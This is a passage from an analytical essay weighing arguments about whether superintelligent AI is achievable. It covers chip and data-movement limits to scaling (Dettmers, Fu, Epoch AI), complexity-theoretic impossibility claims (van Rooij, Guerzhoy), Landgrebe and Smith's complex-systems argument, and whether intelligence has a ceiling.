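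The philosopher Andy Clark, in a comment on the debate for Brockman's website, preferred to divide AI minds into passive and active ones. Passive minds learn from large sets of data and pursue an objective someone else has set, such as winning at Go. Active minds start with only a broad imperative and form their own goals by acting in an environment. His example was machines based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to keep its experience close to what it predicts. He thought only active minds might become conscious in a way we would recognise, and he worried about them most. He also said he would greatly like to see powerful ones, because they would be real explorations of the space of possible minds. People built Cog for much the same reason. Dennett's claim that conscious machines aren't worth building therefore depends on whose interests count.

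Clark's later work fits Dennett's preference for tools better. Clark (2025) argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that people have always built hybrid thinking systems that combine a biological brain with outside resources. A person with an excellent AI tool might achieve a great deal that neither could alone. But the pressure Chalmers described could end this arrangement, because the human half will often be slower.

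### Watson and the agents of 2026

In 2019, Dennett wasn't very frightened of autonomous machines, because he thought "orders of magnitude of difficulty" stood in the way. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He said Watson had taken many person-centuries of work and was less than one per cent of the way to an intelligent conscious AI. Turning it into an autonomous agent would take many more person-centuries, and nobody knew how to do it.

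He made Watson sound more extravagant than it was. At the debate he said it used as much power as a small city, but in his chapter he put the figure at thousands of times what a human brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so five thousand times as much would be 100 kilowatts, enough for perhaps a hundred homes. "Many person-centuries" is also less than it sounds, since a company with a thousand engineers does ten person-centuries of work every year.

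Developers didn't turn Watson into an agent, but by 2026 they had made agents from large language models. In the basic design, a program gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can take, such as running code or opening a file. The model writes out an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit. The program translation that Genewein and colleagues describe shows how much these agents can now do.

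These agents get their overall goals from people but choose many of the steps themselves. At the debate, Chalmers defined an autonomous system as one with a wide variety of goals and the power to achieve them, and said such a system might not need consciousness. Today's agents meet that definition to a considerable degree, though they still fail at many tasks. They also fall between Clark's two categories, because developers train them towards set objectives but they form smaller goals as they work.

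Dennett imagined two ways to turn the pattern-finding systems of 2019 into agents. Engineers could install goals and rules from above, which he thought would be brittle and very hard. Or they could let the systems learn and evolve, but then people would not control how much autonomy the systems gained. Developers now combine these approaches by training models on tasks with checkable results, then giving them written instructions about what to do and avoid. Dennett was right that nobody in 2019 knew how to make a general agent, but he greatly overestimated how long it would take to find out.

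None of this tests his claims about consciousness or moral responsibility. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and an agent that can rewrite a large program still can't be held legally responsible for it. In the interview about his 2017 book, he predicted that "in our own lifetimes" we would see only intelligent tools, and when he died in April 2024 there were still no artificial colleagues in his sense of the word. But people found agents worth building even though the machines couldn't take responsibility, and that is the important point for superintelligence.

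### Whether the benefits carry over

Even if superintelligence could be a tool, it might not be worth much more than human-level AI. According to *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, machines that match people at most tasks could be very valuable because they could take over dangerous work and drudgery, and perhaps replace workers at lower cost. The paper expresses doubt that the same reasoning applies to machines far more capable than people.

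Intelligence may not be a single scale on which more is always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have different abilities that suit their different ways of life. An extra ability can be harmful if it uses too much energy or brings in more information than the animal can sort through in time. The value of a superintelligence would therefore depend on which abilities it had and what people wanted it to do.

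The draft chapter then considers a machine with the greatest possible intelligence of every kind. Nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late to help with climate change. A more limited machine would be easier to build and quicker to answer, but its designers might leave out an ability that the problem required. This is an awkward choice for supporters of superintelligence, but most of them don't have the first kind of machine in mind. Even the demanding definition from Genewein and colleagues requires much less.

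The difficulty of coordination is a stronger objection. Poverty and climate change persist partly because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to be effective, morally acceptable, affordable and quick enough to matter, and even a brilliant plan might fail if the people it depended on refused to cooperate. But new technology can reduce the need for cooperation. If clean electricity became much cheaper than coal, power companies would have a selfish reason to switch, and the chapter acknowledges that a superintelligence might find a cheap remedy. Other goals already need less agreement. In the SelfAwarePatterns discussion of the debate, the blogger suggests fusion power and cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease as problems for a superintelligence, though he notes that it might need data we can't yet provide.

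The chapter mainly concludes that we shouldn't accept serious known harms, such as faster climate change, in the hope that a future superintelligence will repair them. That is sensible when the repair is so uncertain. But the chapter goes too far in saying that without strong evidence of success we have to assume failure is much more likely. A lack of evidence may be a good reason not to gamble, but we can't infer the odds from it.

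It also deals mainly with what superintelligence would do for humanity, but a company or government deciding whether to build it will consider its own gain. A small lead over competitors can be worth a great deal. A trading firm that prices shares a little more accurately than its rivals can take much of their profit, even if the public gains almost nothing. Superintelligence could therefore be a poor investment for the world and still attract developers who are afraid of coming second.

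## The case that chips, power and money will run out first

A developer that is afraid of coming second still needs enough chips, electricity and money. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post of 10 December 2025, that adding more of these will soon bring little further progress. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, and is known for compressing neural networks so that they run on cheaper hardware. He supports using AI, and wrote a month later that people who don't use AI agents will be left behind. A model had produced more than 95 per cent of that later post's text from his dictation, he said.

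Dettmers argues that people who write about superintelligence treat intelligence as abstract, when every calculation happens in a physical device that has to fetch its data from somewhere. As transistors shrink, calculating gets cheaper faster than fetching data does. Chip designers have compensated with a series of one-time improvements, and he thinks they have now used up nearly all of them. He puts the peak in chip performance per dollar at around 2018. Each equal step in ability also takes several times more compute than the one before. Better chips used to absorb most of that growth, but without them it requires more money and electricity. Dettmers expected scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

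A machine that tried to improve itself would face the same rising costs, so he expects even a superintelligence to fill gaps in what AI can do without extending its abilities much further. He also counts physical work as part of AGI and doubts that robots will do much of it profitably. That doubt has little bearing on superintelligence, which concerns intellectual tasks.

### Moving data inside a chip

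A chip keeps small, fast memories beside its arithmetic units and larger ones further away. Dettmers points out that these memories use the same technology, and that the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. He says a manufacturer could easily make a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations a second, but nobody could supply it with data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

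*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives figures for the H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each second, the chip can do about a thousand trillion multiply-and-add steps on 8-bit numbers, but can move only 3.35 trillion bytes to and from its main memory. Unless it does about 299 steps for every byte it moves, some of its arithmetic units sit idle.

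Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Chips do this efficiently because they can use each number many times. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps but moves only about 3n² numbers, or n/3 steps per number. The H100 needs n to be about 900 to run at full speed. If n is 90, it runs at about a tenth of that speed.

Generating text for a single user is much less efficient. The chip has to read every parameter to produce one token, and uses each only once, so it runs at well under one per cent of its capacity. If several hundred users are waiting, the chip can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. This is why Dettmers says only companies with a great many customers can run very large models efficiently.

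Memory has fallen behind arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures show that arithmetic speed rose about eightfold between Nvidia's V100, from 2017, and the H100, while memory speed rose less than fourfold. But these figures don't fit well with the claim that chips peaked around 2018. Both chips' arithmetic speeds are for 16-bit numbers, so the gain didn't come from using shorter ones. Even if an H100 cost three times as much as a V100, arithmetic per dollar more than doubled in five years. That is still progress, though it is slow by the industry's standards and slower than the 1.5 times a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for hardware.

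Dettmers is more convincing about the improvements that can be made only once. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data a chip has to move, and using 4 bits halves it again. Only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit, and his own research suggests that going below 4 bits mostly trades one drawback for another. His list also includes special circuits for multiplying matrices and memory stacked close to the processor. However, engineers found the six gains he lists one after another, and he gives no strong reason why they won't find a seventh.

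He makes a similar claim about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. He thinks it combines nearby and distant information about as efficiently as hardware allows, which would leave little for a cleverer designer to improve. This may be right, but he offers no proof. His comparison with biology also adds little support. He says human brains can't get larger because a pregnant woman couldn't supply the energy, but the studies that Cordey and colleagues pooled cast doubt on this limit.

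### Splitting the work among chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips, which makes the problem of moving data harder. Developers can give each chip different text, different layers of the network (the successive stages that turn text into a prediction) or a different slice of one layer, and they usually combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's research, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers divided the text 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the contents of each layer 8 ways, using 4,096 chips. Dividing the work further makes each multiplication smaller, and chips spend more time waiting for each other's results.

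Some of the work also has to happen in sequence. A training program processes a batch of text, adjusts the parameters, then starts the next batch with the new values. Larger batches reduce the number of adjustments needed, but past a certain size they hardly help, because a smaller batch already gives a good enough estimate of how to adjust the parameters. A bigger network needs more text, so it usually needs more adjustments too.

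Epoch AI has estimated the largest training run that could finish in three months, however many chips its developers bought. Suppose a network has 400 trillion parameters and 120 layers, and learns from 20 tokens per parameter in batches of four million tokens. Its parameters must be adjusted two billion times, which leaves about four milliseconds for each adjustment. Each adjustment involves 480 multiplications in sequence, two per layer on the way forward and two on the way back. Each multiplication takes at least nine microseconds because of delays in starting the calculation and passing on the result. Together they take just over four milliseconds, so this network is about as large as could be trained in three months. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

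Chips would sit idle long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that three-month runs become noticeably wasteful beyond about 10²⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI puts the figure at 2 × 10²⁸. A developer could exceed these limits but would get less from each extra chip. The H100 has a lower limit than the chip it replaced because its arithmetic improved more than its connections did.

The largest known training run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around 2028. That date is close to Dettmers's, partly for the same reasons, but scaling could continue after it with growing waste.

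There are also several ways to raise the limit. The largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, so a six-month run could use four times as much compute as a three-month one. If each step took a tenth as long, the limit would rise a hundredfold. Larger batches look more practical. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that useful batch sizes grow faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed, and Epoch AI calculates that the waste would then not begin until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Networks with fewer, wider layers would help too, but researchers have published little about how well they perform.

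Data movement limits a single, tightly coordinated training run. Copies of a finished model can work in separate buildings without exchanging data. Later training on tasks with checkable answers is also easier to spread out, because much of it consists of copies making separate attempts. Data movement could therefore stop networks from getting much bigger without preventing developers from running enormous numbers of copies.

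### What the scaling curve costs

Dettmers's other main premise is that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. He thinks this is true of most fields. In physics, individuals once made fundamental discoveries, while colliders costing billions now mostly rule theories out. For AI, the classic evidence is a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, in which a network's prediction error falls as compute to the power −0.05. If k is the increase in compute that halves the error, then

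k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

Developers would have to double their compute twenty times to halve the error once, and another twenty times to halve it again.

How long this takes depends on what else is improving. If the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate continued, a millionfold increase would take:

| What keeps growing | Combined growth per year | Years needed |
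|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and methods | 11.25 times | 5.7 |
| Hardware and methods | 4.5 times | 9.2 |
| Methods alone | 3 times | 12.6 |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 34 |

Spending is the least likely to keep growing at its current pace, since growth of 2.5 times a year for 5.7 years would multiply it by about 190. But even if budgets stopped growing and chips stopped improving, better methods alone would provide the millionfold increase in under thirteen years if they kept delivering a threefold gain each year. Dettmers would reply that methods have diminishing returns too, because most new ideas refine old ones. That is plausible, and nobody knows how long methods can keep improving at that rate.

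The million-fold figure comes from Kaplan and colleagues' curve, which covers the whole error, including the part that no amount of compute could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated out that part in 2022. From their results, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive an exponent of about −1/6 for the removable error, so halving it takes only about 2⁶, or 64, times the compute.

Progress takes exponentially more resources on either curve, so Dettmers is right about the general pattern. But the pattern alone isn't enough to predict when the limit will come. A 64-fold increase in compute would take about two years if all three rates hold, while a millionfold increase might take decades. His forecast of one or two more years depends on his claim that chips have almost stopped improving.

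### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu thinks today's systems are nowhere near the limits of existing hardware, according to Together AI's summary of the post, *Research POV* (2025). Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and answering users' questions often uses less than 10 per cent.

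Perfect utilisation in training would therefore give a fivefold gain, though doubling utilisation to 40 per cent seems more realistic. Even a fivefold gain equals only about fifteen months of growth from hardware and spending combined. There is more room for improvement in inference, where raising utilisation from 5 per cent to 50 would cut the number of chips needed by nine-tenths. However, utilisation in inference is low largely because chips are waiting for memory, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Fu's engineers can reduce the waiting with better software, but they can't recover all the idle capacity.

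Fu's other main point is that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models available in December 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely begun to produce results. This is a good answer to Dettmers, who had called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and suggested that Google's latest Gemini model might signal a plateau. It also makes Dettmers's forecast harder to test, because models could keep improving for a year or more after chips stopped improving.

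The two men discussed their essays in January in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They agreed that AI's impact comes from how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu also said that agents could already help write the software that controls AI chips, which he called the "final boss" of programming. If so, AI may help developers recover some of the capacity they now waste.

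### Electricity and capital

An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power about 700,000 of them. At 20 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the scale at which Epoch AI expects efficiency to fall, would need about 20 gigawatts to finish in the same time, or 10 if Fu's engineers doubled the utilisation.

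If the growth rate Epoch AI measured continued from 2024 to 2030, the largest training run would use between 2 × 10²⁹ and 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On H100s at 20 per cent utilisation, that would take 200 to 800 gigawatts. The United States uses nearly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average. But if chips became 1.5 times more energy-efficient every year, 2029 chips would be about 17 times as efficient as the H100, and the same runs would need 12 to 47 gigawatts. That is still an extraordinary amount for one project, though China has added more generating capacity in a single year. Whether power runs out by 2030 therefore depends heavily on whether Dettmers is right about chips.

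Capital may be harder to find. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion, mostly for chips, so ten would cost $500 billion. A hundred would cost $5 trillion, about a sixth of what the American economy produces in a year. Chips also age quickly. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner of ten gigawatts has to earn about $100 billion a year just to replace it. Investors might pay for one more tenfold increase in the hope of a large return, but two would strain even the richest countries.

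Dettmers sees another danger for investors. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai built models nearly as good as the leading ones with far less hardware, and if cheaper methods can match the gains from scale, a huge data centre becomes a liability. This could well ruin some companies, but it would be an odd reason to doubt that superintelligence is coming, because progress would then need less hardware.

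In *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor estimates that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic would go from just over 1 gigawatt to about 3 during 2026. The contributor also mentions a claim of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. These figures are rough, drawn partly from a podcast interview and partly from interpolation, and they include power used to serve customers. They suggest that supply was still growing about threefold a year. On the earlier calculation, 10 gigawatts would put a company near the point where data movement starts to waste its chips.

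The rapid expansion of AI data centres puts pressure on suppliers. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as data centres bought up the supply. Developers who can't get a large enough grid connection often turn to gas turbines, but turbine manufacturers have years of orders to fill. These shortages slow expansion and make it more expensive, but high prices also encourage suppliers to build more factories. The shortages are better reasons to expect superintelligence to be delayed than to expect it never to arrive.

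### How to tell whether Dettmers was right

Dettmers's two years run until December 2027, so it is too early to judge his prediction. The evidence from the first year is mildly against it. Developers were still releasing new flagship models in November 2026, and the program translation and mathematical proof that Genewein and colleagues describe are hard to reconcile with a plateau. But a few impressive results don't show how fast systems are improving overall, or why.

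Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from scaling, because there is no public estimate of the compute that went into the leading closed models of 2026. Their developers probably combined bigger training runs, better methods and longer chains of reasoning. If most of the gains came from better methods, Dettmers could be right that scaling is nearly exhausted and still be wrong about where AI is heading.

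Anyone making this case would also have to show that the available compute isn't enough. A limit of 10²⁹ or 10³⁰ FLOP on training runs would prevent superintelligence only if building it took more than that, and nobody knows how much it takes. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts, so an electricity shortage can permanently rule out only methods that use far more power.

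The strongest evidence for Dettmers's view would be a clear slowdown in AI progress while companies were still adding compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, would be a reasonable way to look for one. Given the lag that Fu describes, the period to watch runs to about the end of 2028. Dettmers would have been right about scaling if, by then, the best score was rising much more slowly despite several times more compute, and new chips offered hardly any more performance per dollar. A fall in AI share prices or a government limit on training could also slow the index's rise, but neither would be evidence that chips had reached their limit.

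## The case that building a mind is computationally intractable

Some cognitive scientists think that the computation needed to build a mind doubles with each slight increase in the size of the task. More chips and cheaper electricity would hardly help with that, though they would ease most of the problems Dettmers describes.

Suppose a courier wants to load parcels into two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. The simplest method is to try every split. Each extra parcel doubles the number of splits, because it can go in either van with every earlier arrangement. A computer that checks a billion splits a second would need this long to try them all:

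| Parcels | Ways to split them | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 537 million | half a second |
| 60 | 5.8 × 10¹⁷ | 18 years |
| 61 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 20 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parcels in the same time. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method of solving it takes time that grows this fast on at least some inputs. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it never grows faster than some fixed power of its size. For example, sorting n parcels by weight takes at most about n² comparisons, so a hundred parcels need no more than 10,000.

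The van problem is NP-hard. This means a method that solved it quickly for every possible set of parcels would also quickly solve thousands of other problems whose answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years. Most researchers believe none exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

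In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue formally that building a mind is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they argue that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is then:

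- **Given:** a maximum program length K, and a way to draw examples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- **Find:** a program A, no longer than K, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than chance would.

The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ contains those that people might show in s. The margin ε(n) can be tiny. It may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would suit a situation, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With situations of 100 bits and a margin of 1/n², the program would have to succeed just 1.01 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program on every attempt, so long as the chance of finding one isn't vanishingly small.

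To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The examples are strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which is true. This is hard even though the two cases are so different, because a short program can produce labels that look random to anyone who doesn't know the program.

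The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process many times.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor.
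5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions.

The hard part is finding the program. Running it might be easy, just as a combination lock opens at once for someone who knows the combination. The theorem is therefore consistent with human thought being tractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that human-like AI made by learning from data is "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They call anything engineers might build in the next few decades a decoy that may seem human in casual use but will fail rigorous tests. They conclude the same about individual abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building a mind one ability at a time, because a quick way to make the parts and join them would be a quick way to make the whole.

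### Human data and arbitrary data

The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at step 2. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce AI-by-Learning, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer could sample quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. The theorem establishes only that no fast method can learn every distribution that can be sampled quickly, and computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s.

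The proof does not depend on the examples being about people. Guerzhoy points out that someone could replace human behaviour with labels for photographs, leave the mathematics unchanged and "prove" that learning to recognise images is intractable. Yet neural networks have been recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, since 2012. The same substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones, a task that only requires averaging the pixels.

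Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because actual engineers have messier data than Dr Ingenia. But as Guerzhoy notes, they also made the problem harder in one respect, by requiring a method that can cope with any distribution. Their result is therefore not necessarily a lower bound.

Guerzhoy reports one answer from the authors. Both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij imply that the proof's restriction to distributions a computer can sample quickly is important. This restriction rules out some distributions, but many that remain have nothing to do with people. For example, a computer can produce gibberish quickly. Guerzhoy seems right that the theorem doesn't establish the paper's headline claim, though he adds that he hasn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour might still be intractable to learn for some reason nobody has yet identified.

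### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem can be intractable in general but easy in nearly every case that arises in practice. Suppose the courier has 60 parcels, each weighing a whole number of kilograms up to 100. A program can go through the parcels one at a time, keeping a list of every total weight that some selection of the parcels so far could reach. No total exceeds 6,000 kilograms, so the program needs at most about 360,000 steps, whereas trying every split would have taken 18 years. The van problem is hard only when the weights have so many digits that the list of totals becomes enormous, and couriers don't weigh parcels that precisely.

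An earlier intractability result in machine learning turned out not to be a practical barrier. Finding the best possible parameters for a neural network is NP-hard in the worst case, but developers train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters because good parameters are enough and are much easier to find than the best ones.

Whether the intractability argument applies in practice depends on whether human behaviour resembles the worst cases a mathematician could devise or the easier ones that usually arise. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Sentences follow grammar, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people in similar situations tend to do similar things. Learning methods can exploit this structure through an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. For example, the networks that first did well on the image-recognition benchmark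 ImageNet look for the same features everywhere in a picture, which helps them recognise a cat wherever it appears. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no single bias suits every conceivable problem, but developers only need one that suits the problems found in the real world.

Some human behaviour is very hard to learn from examples. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key and uses each part of it only once, nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text. A patient person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour might seem to include some of the hardest learning problems. Guerzhoy considers whether this could repair the proof. He replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the person's working, and that the problem may no longer be interesting if they don't. People can't guess a secret key either, and a machine can run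 the encryption program once someone gives it the key.

Guerzhoy's later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them was intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. A less drastic explanation is that evolution did not require solving a worst-case problem.

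This argument has limits. Evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not contradict the AI-by-Learning theorem. Shulman and Bostrom's point also applies, since we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved however rarely that happens. But "exponentially unlikely" can mean far rarer than one planet in a trillion. A hundred coin tosses all come up heads about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a problem the size of a human mind would presumably involve much worse odds.

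### Whether a superintelligence has to imitate people

AI-by-Learning is a test of whether a program behaves like a person. A program succeeds when it does something that a person might do in the same situation, so a proof that no mathematician could have written would count as a mistake. A superintelligence could therefore fail the test by outperforming people. This makes the theorem about human-level AI a poor guide to anything beyond that level.

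The theorem also doesn't directly cover training on tasks with checkable results, which doesn't depend on imitating people. A similar theorem for that kind of training might start from the fact that deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence would have no quick way to find every short proof. But human mathematicians don't have one either, and to surpass them a machine only has to find proofs that they miss. It seems very unlikely that people have already found every proof that can feasibly be found.

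Imitation is still relevant to some of the tasks a superintelligence would have to master, such as negotiation, because they depend on anticipating what people will do. If human behaviour were impossible to learn from examples, a machine might fail at these tasks. But people learn to anticipate each other much better than chance from fairly few examples. Evolution has prepared their brains for this, so their success doesn't show that a machine starting from nothing would manage it, but it does suggest that the right inductive bias makes a large difference.

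### The brain as a complex system

Van Rooij and colleagues grant Dr Ingenia perfect data and assume that the mind is computable. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith grant neither. They argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mathematics can't describe the brain well enough for anyone to reproduce its intelligence. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

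1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough for engineers to rely on it.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires such a model.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and superintelligence is too.

They define a complex system as one whose behaviour depends on a long history, not only on its last state or two. Averaging over that history loses information that matters for the system's future. They say even a good approximation will drift exponentially far from reality, and they give turbulence as one of the simplest examples. They think human-level AI is impossible in much the same way as a perpetual motion machine.

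Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies that "cannot" in this argument could mean either that nobody now knows how to model complex systems or that no method of modelling them could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the stronger meaning and compare their result with Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable. They argue that known types of mathematics fail, and they rely on the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no new type will succeed.

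Someone living before Isaac Newton might have been just as sure that mathematics would never explain how things move. Little can therefore be inferred from our not having a new mathematics of complex systems, though this doesn't show that one is coming. At most, Landgrebe and Smith have identified a practical limit that a thousand more years of mathematics might remove.

The third premise is a bigger problem for the argument, because developers may not need such mathematics. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its inner workings in detail, from simulating it, which only means getting similar results. AI only needs to get within the range of human ability. There is no standard human brain, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic storms without forecasting the next real one.

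Landgrebe and Smith also expect more of machines than of people. They object that a program may miss a pun or give a routine answer to someone in an emergency, and they want driverless cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that people miss puns and mishandle emergencies too, and that a driverless car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He argues that every mind has to work with partial models of the world, because a complete model would contain too much to use. Hot-air balloonists, for example, would fly worse if they tried to calculate the motion of each atom in the balloon.

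Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say we can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, forgetting that there are rockets. This is a fair criticism of their third premise, but it gives less reason for optimism, because showing that one method fails doesn't provide another that works. He doubted that language models would be enough on their own and expected them to need separate programs for common sense and logical reasoning.

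### The evidence from trained systems

Landgrebe and Smith claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, though without understanding what it was saying. Later systems do it better, over much longer conversations, and have learned a good deal of the reasoning that he expected to require separate programs. They still make mistakes in long conversations, but it is no longer plausible that developers can't collect useful data. Nobody built these systems by emulating a brain, so their abilities are also strong evidence against the third premise.

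The AI-by-Learning theorem holds for arbitrary distributions, so no trained system can refute it. But trained systems can test whether the theorem is informative about human data. It sets a very low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI fails to clear it. Yet by 2024, language models choosing the next word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands already usually picked one that fit, which a random choice would hardly ever do.

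They would answer that success in simple situations proves little, because the computation required only becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. No finite test could contradict them, since the theorem gives no level of complexity at which learning must fail. But current models can also continue a text sensibly after reading several hundred pages, or millions of bits. If human writing were a worst case, models should do about as badly on it as random choice. Models do much better, which is strong evidence that writing, at least, is not a worst case.

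Success on text doesn't show that everything people do is equally learnable, or that present methods will reach human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that rapid progress doesn't make human-level AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

Their claim that machines differ from people under careful testing may well hold too. A model can write a correct program and then fail at something a child finds easy, and its mistakes often look nothing like ours. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result could count against them. The difference between machines and people also matters less for superintelligence than for psychology, because a chemist looking for a new drug has little reason to care whether the machine that finds it thinks like a chemist.

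## The case that intelligence has a ceiling close to the human level

Even if engineers can build a machine that matches people, there may be little above our level for it to reach. Chalmers listed this possibility as a limit in intelligence space and thought it unlikely. Several well-known writers disagree with him, though they don't all mean the same thing by a ceiling. Some think people can already understand anything there is to understand, and others think every gain in one mental ability brings a loss in another.

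### Measures, tasks and usefulness

A measure has a ceiling because of how it is scored. Nobody can get more than 100 per cent in a school exam, but two pupils with full marks may know very different amounts, and a harder exam would show the difference.

The ceiling on performance at a task comes from the task itself. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a player who never makes a mistake has nothing left to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no real computer could finish that search. Players can only get closer to perfection, as programs have by overtaking every human champion. Chance and missing information also limit performance. Nobody can correctly call more than half of all fair coin tosses in the long run. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner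 would have to do experiments, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

Performance can also keep improving after the gains stop being useful. For example, a satnav accurate to a millimetre would get a driver home no sooner than one accurate to a metre.

Ord also separates the limits of intelligence from the limits of a particular way of producing it. The best possible neural network might fall far short of what another design could do with the same compute, and training data may lack information that a system needs for some skills. If AI stopped improving slightly above the human level, the cause might be neural networks or their data, and much greater intelligence could still be possible.

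### The Legg–Hutter scale

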